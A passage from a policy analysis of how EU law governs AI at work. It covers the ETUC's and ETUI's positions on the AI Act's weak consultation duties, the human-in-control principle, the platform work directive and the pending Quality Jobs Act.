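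The ETUC overstates the effect of moving machinery out from under the Act when it calls the period until August 2028 a "two-year limbo". The amendment also postponed the high-risk rules for AI in other regulated products to the same date, so the forklift's maker would have had to wait until then anyway. The move matters more if the Commission is late or weakens the requirements. If machinery had stayed under the Act, the full requirements would have applied automatically in August 2028. The requirements now depend on what the Commission writes, though the amendment requires a level of protection consistent with the Act.

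Until the Machinery Regulation has its own AI standards, manufacturers may use those developed for the AI Act. The ETUC accepts that this provides some continuity but argues that standards cannot replace the law, because they can only set out how to meet a requirement that legislation contains. In *James Elliott*, the Court likewise treated the harmonised standard as a means of implementing a directive. The forklift's maker, for example, can follow an AI Act standard voluntarily, but the standard gives a presumption of conformity with AI requirements that the Commission has yet to add. A competitor that ignores the standard would still have to meet the Machinery Regulation's general safety requirements, but not the AI Act's specific rules on data or record-keeping.

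The ETUC also fears that legislators will narrow the definition of a safety component further. The 2026 amendment excludes AI used solely for purposes such as convenience or efficiency, but it keeps any system whose failure would endanger health and safety, so its wording still covers the forklift's emergency brake.

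## Worker participation, the call for a separate directive and union positions

Giorgi wanted workers' representatives to scrutinise AI through the rights they already have at the workplace. These rights vary in strength. If a retailer plans to introduce the shift scheduler that ranks staff by punctuality, a right to information means it must tell workers' representatives about the program. A right to consultation means it must also hear their views before it decides, and codetermination means it needs their agreement. German works councils have codetermination over technical devices designed to monitor employees' behaviour or performance, so a German retailer with a works council could not switch the scheduler on until the council agreed or a conciliation committee settled the dispute.

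### The lost duty to consult

The AI Act gives workers only the weakest of these rights. Under Article 26(7), an employer must inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at the workplace. The article sets no minimum notice period and gives nobody a right to a reply. In *Towards a quality jobs act*, a briefing by the European Parliament's research service, Pape (2026) also notes that the Act requires employers only to inform workers and ensure human oversight.

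The text Parliament approved on 14 June 2023 would have required employers to consult workers' representatives "with a view to reaching an agreement" before introducing a high-risk system. This duty was dropped in negotiations with the Council. The adopted Act mentions consulting workers only in Recital 92, which preserves duties under other laws.

In *AI*, a press release issued on the day of the vote, the ETUC welcomed three additions: the duty to consult, a clause allowing countries to limit AI at work, which became Article 2(11), and an assessment of the system's impact on fundamental rights. The adopted Act kept this assessment, but among employers it mainly binds public bodies and private companies that provide public services, so an ordinary retailer or warehouse operator does not have to carry one out.

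The loss of the duty to consult matters less in large companies than in small ones. A 2002 EU directive already requires consultation on decisions likely to lead to substantial changes in work organisation. Depending on the country, it covers companies with at least 50 employees or establishments with at least 20. Scheduling software that rearranges everyone's week probably counts as such a change, but software that scores customer-service calls might not, and the employer is the first to decide. Parliament's text would have avoided this question by requiring consultation on every high-risk system, but it referred to the 2002 directive and so might still have exempted small companies.

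### Human-in-control and the cockpit

In the opening chapter of the 2024 book, Ponce del Castillo proposed human-in-control as the second principle for governing AI, alongside precaution. She regarded AI as an extension of conventional automation and quoted a maxim from a 1996 work by Charles Billings, a NASA specialist in aviation automation: "If it is technically and economically feasible to automate a function, automate it."

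Billings wanted designers to start from the pilot instead. Pilots are responsible for the flight, so they must be in command. To be in command they must be involved, and to be involved they must be informed. But information alone is not enough. A crew may know exactly what the autopilot is doing and still react too slowly when it fails, because they have had no active part in flying the aircraft.

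The people in Ponce del Castillo's case studies had too little of this involvement. Serbian social workers could click on "urgent", "check" or "inform", and had three days to verify an urgent case, but could not correct the data or override the decision. British teachers supplied the estimated grades and rankings that the grading algorithm used, though it is unclear whether the teachers interviewed by the exam regulator knew it planned to use an algorithm. The French tax authorities developed their swimming-pool detector without involving land surveyors.

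The AI Act partly meets this demand by requiring that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to disregard its output or stop it. If the Serbian system counted as high-risk AI, its lack of an override would be hard to reconcile with this rule.

The comparison with aviation works less well for the workers whom a system manages. A pilot operates the autopilot and is also on board. A manager operates a shift scheduler, and the worker whose hours it sets is more like a passenger. The manager could have full control in Billings's sense while the worker had no say. Human-in-control therefore protects workers only if they or their representatives must be involved, which requires at least a right to consultation.

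### Openings in the adopted Act

The June 2024 Wolters Kluwer article looked for ways to get workers involved under the Act as adopted. It called the Act a "landmark piece of legislation" and listed five openings:

- **Risk assessment:** Once employers have informed representatives about a system, as Article 26(7) requires, the representatives can seek a part in assessing its risks.
- **Standards:** National unions can contribute to the drafting through the ETUC, although without a vote.
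- **AI literacy:** Representatives can press for training and for instructions that employees understand.
- **Human oversight:** Employees can be among the people who oversee a system, and may notice when an employer uses it for something other than its intended purpose.
- **Codes of conduct:** Representatives can ask employers to develop voluntary codes together with them.

None of these openings gives workers' representatives a right to take part. The employer chooses who oversees the system and can decline to write a code. The 2026 amendment also weakened the literacy duty. The article argues more convincingly that fines give employers a reason to want problems found early, which representatives can use as leverage. It also suggests asking employers to comply before the legal deadlines, which is more useful now that the high-risk rules for employment will not apply until December 2027.

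The article is far more conciliatory than the 2021 brief, in which Ponce del Castillo described the proposal as stacked in favour of providers. The Act had improved since the original proposal, with the addition of Articles 2(11) and 26(7), but timing probably explains more of the difference. In 2021 critics could still hope to change the text, whereas in June 2024 unions had to work with it. The article still maintains the 2021 demand, and ends by presenting Article 2(11) as an opportunity to propose an instrument dedicated to AI at work.

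### What labour law adds

In their 2025 Cambridge University Press chapter, *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Law*, Ponce del Castillo and Taes started from the subordination of workers to their employers. An employer may direct, monitor and discipline workers, and labour law tries to offset this imbalance through minimum working conditions and collective rights. They argued that the AI Act gives workers no specific rights.

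The Act creates few rights for workers as such. But Article 86 lets a person significantly affected by a decision based on a high-risk system ask the deployer to explain the system's role, if they consider that the decision harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. A rejected applicant or dismissed employee could use this right. Unlike consultation, which is collective and takes place beforehand, it belongs to individuals and applies only after the decision.

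The chapter's account of three cases in Amsterdam shows the difference. The App Drivers and Couriers Union used the GDPR to seek information from the ride-hailing platforms Uber and Ola, including about automated decisions to deactivate drivers' accounts. In March 2021 the district court rejected most of the claims, partly because the platforms had shown that staff intervened in the decisions. In April 2023 the appeal court found insufficient evidence of human intervention and ordered the companies to disclose more. The drivers therefore needed two more years of litigation to obtain information they could have used before the systems were introduced.

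Ponce del Castillo and Taes wanted workers' representatives to have access to the technical documentation that the Act requires providers to write. They also wanted representatives to help assess risks throughout a system's life, and suggested that representatives might become "data representatives" who identify digital risks for their colleagues. They did not think access to source code would help much by itself. Workers need to know what a system is for, how it fits into their workplace and which data it collects about them.

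### The proposed directive

These proposals need a legal basis other than the internal market. The separate directive that Ponce del Castillo called for in June 2021 could rest on Article 153 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which covers social policy. Directives under this article set minimum requirements that member states may exceed, so De Stefano's worry about a "ceiling" would not apply. Codetermination would be harder for unions to win than information and consultation rights, because the Council must approve it unanimously, while the others need only a qualified majority.

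In December 2021, the Commission proposed a directive on platform work. The ETUI published a brief on the draft in 2022 and, in September 2024, an analysis that treated the directive as a model for other workplaces. The directive requires platforms to explain their automated systems, involve workers' representatives in evaluating the effects and review contested decisions. It also bars platforms from using these systems in ways that put undue pressure on workers or endanger their health, and the AI Act contains no comparable rule.

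Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026). The directive covers only platform work, and Aloisi and De Stefano argue in *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* (2026) that other laws do not fill the gap for conventional employees. The AI Act does not cover management software outside its definition of AI, and a system can comply with the GDPR while setting unreasonable targets. They cite an October 2026 survey in which 42 per cent of small, medium-sized and mid-cap companies in the EU said they already used AI or algorithmic management.

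### How far the institute shaped union positions

The ETUC came to support a separate directive after Ponce del Castillo did. Isabelle Schömann, then the ETUC's confederal secretary, called the Act's high-risk approach "questionable" in a letter to members of the European Parliament on 7 June 2021, *European Trade Union Confederation Assessment of the AI regulation*. She wanted every workplace AI system to be classified as high-risk, with outside assessment of employment systems and a place for unions on the Act's governing board. She also wanted the Act to require compliance with workers' existing rights to information, consultation and participation. But she did not ask for a separate directive, and neither did the ETUC in its nearly identical statement, *Commission's proposal for a regulation on Artificial Intelligence*.

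The letter and Ponce del Castillo's brief appeared in the same month, so their similarities are not evidence of who influenced whom. In December 2022 the ETUC's executive committee adopted a resolution calling for a directive on algorithmic systems at work. In the June 2023 press release, Schömann called for a dedicated directive to put the "human in control" principle into practice. The ETUC may have taken the idea of a directive from the institute, but it could equally have taken it from the Commission's platform work proposal, which appeared between the brief and the resolution.

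The human-in-control principle probably passed from the unions to the ETUI. In 2020 the ETUC and the main European employers' organisations signed a framework agreement on digitalisation that included it. In the letter, Schömann also listed AI systems "in which humans remain in control" among the ETUC's demands of October 2020. Ponce del Castillo made her fullest argument for the principle in the 2024 book, so she seems to have developed an idea that unions and employers had already negotiated. On precaution she came first, having argued for it in February 2020, eight months before those ETUC demands.

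Schömann and the 2025 Cambridge chapter are closest in wording on AI literacy. Schömann wanted workers to be "critically aware about the role and impact of working with AI systems", and the chapter defines AI literacy as a critical understanding of the role of AI systems and their impact on one's work. Both may derive from Ponce del Castillo's 2020 brief, in which she wrote that future rules should address workers' ability to understand AI.

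The ETUC cited no ETUI publication in the letter, the statement or the 2023 press release, but this is only weak evidence against influence because such texts rarely have references. The personal links are stronger evidence that the institute had influence. Schömann had been a researcher at the ETUI before she joined the ETUC's leadership, Giorgi wrote for the institute's book while working for the ETUC, and trade unionists attend the institute's AI courses. The institute probably helped the ETUC settle on a directive, but with contacts this close, ideas could have passed in both directions without being written down.

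### Employers' objections and the evidence on consultation

Employers' organisations signed the 2020 agreement, so they can hardly object to human control as a principle. They object mainly to more legislation. Pape reports that BusinessEurope, which represents employers at EU level, warns against measures that could undermine social dialogue or harm competitiveness through excessive regulation. It considers job quality in Europe generally good.

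The argument about social dialogue has some force against detailed rules, which leave employers and unions less to negotiate, but much less against a duty to consult, which gives them an occasion to negotiate and leaves the result to them. Competitiveness is a more serious concern for small companies. A shop with fifteen employees may find it hard to assess the risks of scheduling software that it bought from a vendor and cannot inspect.

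Opposition to new rules also had substantial support in the European Economic and Social Committee (EESC). In January 2025 its members rejected a counter-opinion by 136 votes to 112, with 11 abstentions. In the opinion it adopted, the committee insists that legislative or other initiatives should close the gaps in workers' protection and keep humans in control whenever they interact with machines.

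Unions reply that consultation also benefits companies. In its 2023 press release, the ETUC cited an OECD report that found workers were more likely to report positive effects from AI when their employer had consulted them through their unions. But employers who consult may also treat their staff better in other ways, which could explain the result.

An experiment can deal with this problem better than a survey. According to Aloisi and De Stefano, an OECD experiment in three German firms found that consulting workers preserved the productivity gains from AI while improving job quality. This is useful evidence against the claim that consultation must reduce productivity. However, three firms are a small sample, and many German companies have long experience of works councils with real powers. Consultation might be slower and more expensive in a company that would first have to elect workers'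 representatives.

Aloisi and De Stefano want more than consultation. They argue that workers have no real influence if they hear about a system only shortly before it is installed, and that collective bargaining should cover both its design and its introduction.

### The Quality Jobs Act

In September 2024, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen asked Roxana Mînzatu, the incoming commissioner for social affairs, for "an initiative on algorithmic management", a term that did not commit the Commission to legislation. The Commission has been working towards a proposal since then. Support for the idea extended beyond the ETUI and the ETUC, as Social Europe's *Open letter* on the subject illustrates.

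In December 2025 Parliament formally requested a directive on digitalisation, AI and algorithmic management at work, with transparency, human oversight, data protection, and information and consultation for workers. The Commission may refuse such a request if it gives reasons. That month the Commission also began consulting unions and employers on a Quality Jobs Act, which Agence Europe's *AI at work, health, subcontracting* described as either a law or a package of initiatives, "not all of them legislative". In its January 2026 reply, the ETUC (2026) called for binding EU legislation on algorithmic management.

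The second consultation on the Quality Jobs Act ran from 20 July to 28 September 2026. The European Commission's *Commission opens second-phase consultation on Quality Jobs Act* (2026) lists algorithmic management as one of five areas. The stated aims were to make automated decisions more transparent and human-centred and to protect employees from excessive monitoring. According to industriAll Europe, a federation of industrial unions, the ETUC replied that the consultation covered the right issues but that non-legislative measures would not bring the necessary change. *The EU Quality Jobs Act*, a note by the law firm DLA Piper, adds that the Commission had not confirmed whether it would propose one directive or several instruments.

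At the end of November, Mînzatu hoped the Commission would adopt the act in early December. The Commission had not yet published it on 1 December, when 800 workers rallied outside its headquarters in Brussels. EFBWW, the European federation of building and wood workers' unions, organised the rally with two other federations. Their demands concerned subcontracting, labour agencies and inspections, and they said they would judge the act by whether it contained binding rules on subcontracting and labour intermediation. They made no demands about algorithmic management, so the ETUC's call for rules on it has to compete with other union priorities.

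If the Commission proposes a directive, Parliament and the Council will have to agree on the text, and member states will then need time to transpose it into national law. The transposition deadline for the Platform Work Directive falls five years after the Commission proposed it. At the same pace, member states would have until the end of 2031 to transpose a directive on algorithmic management proposed in December 2026.
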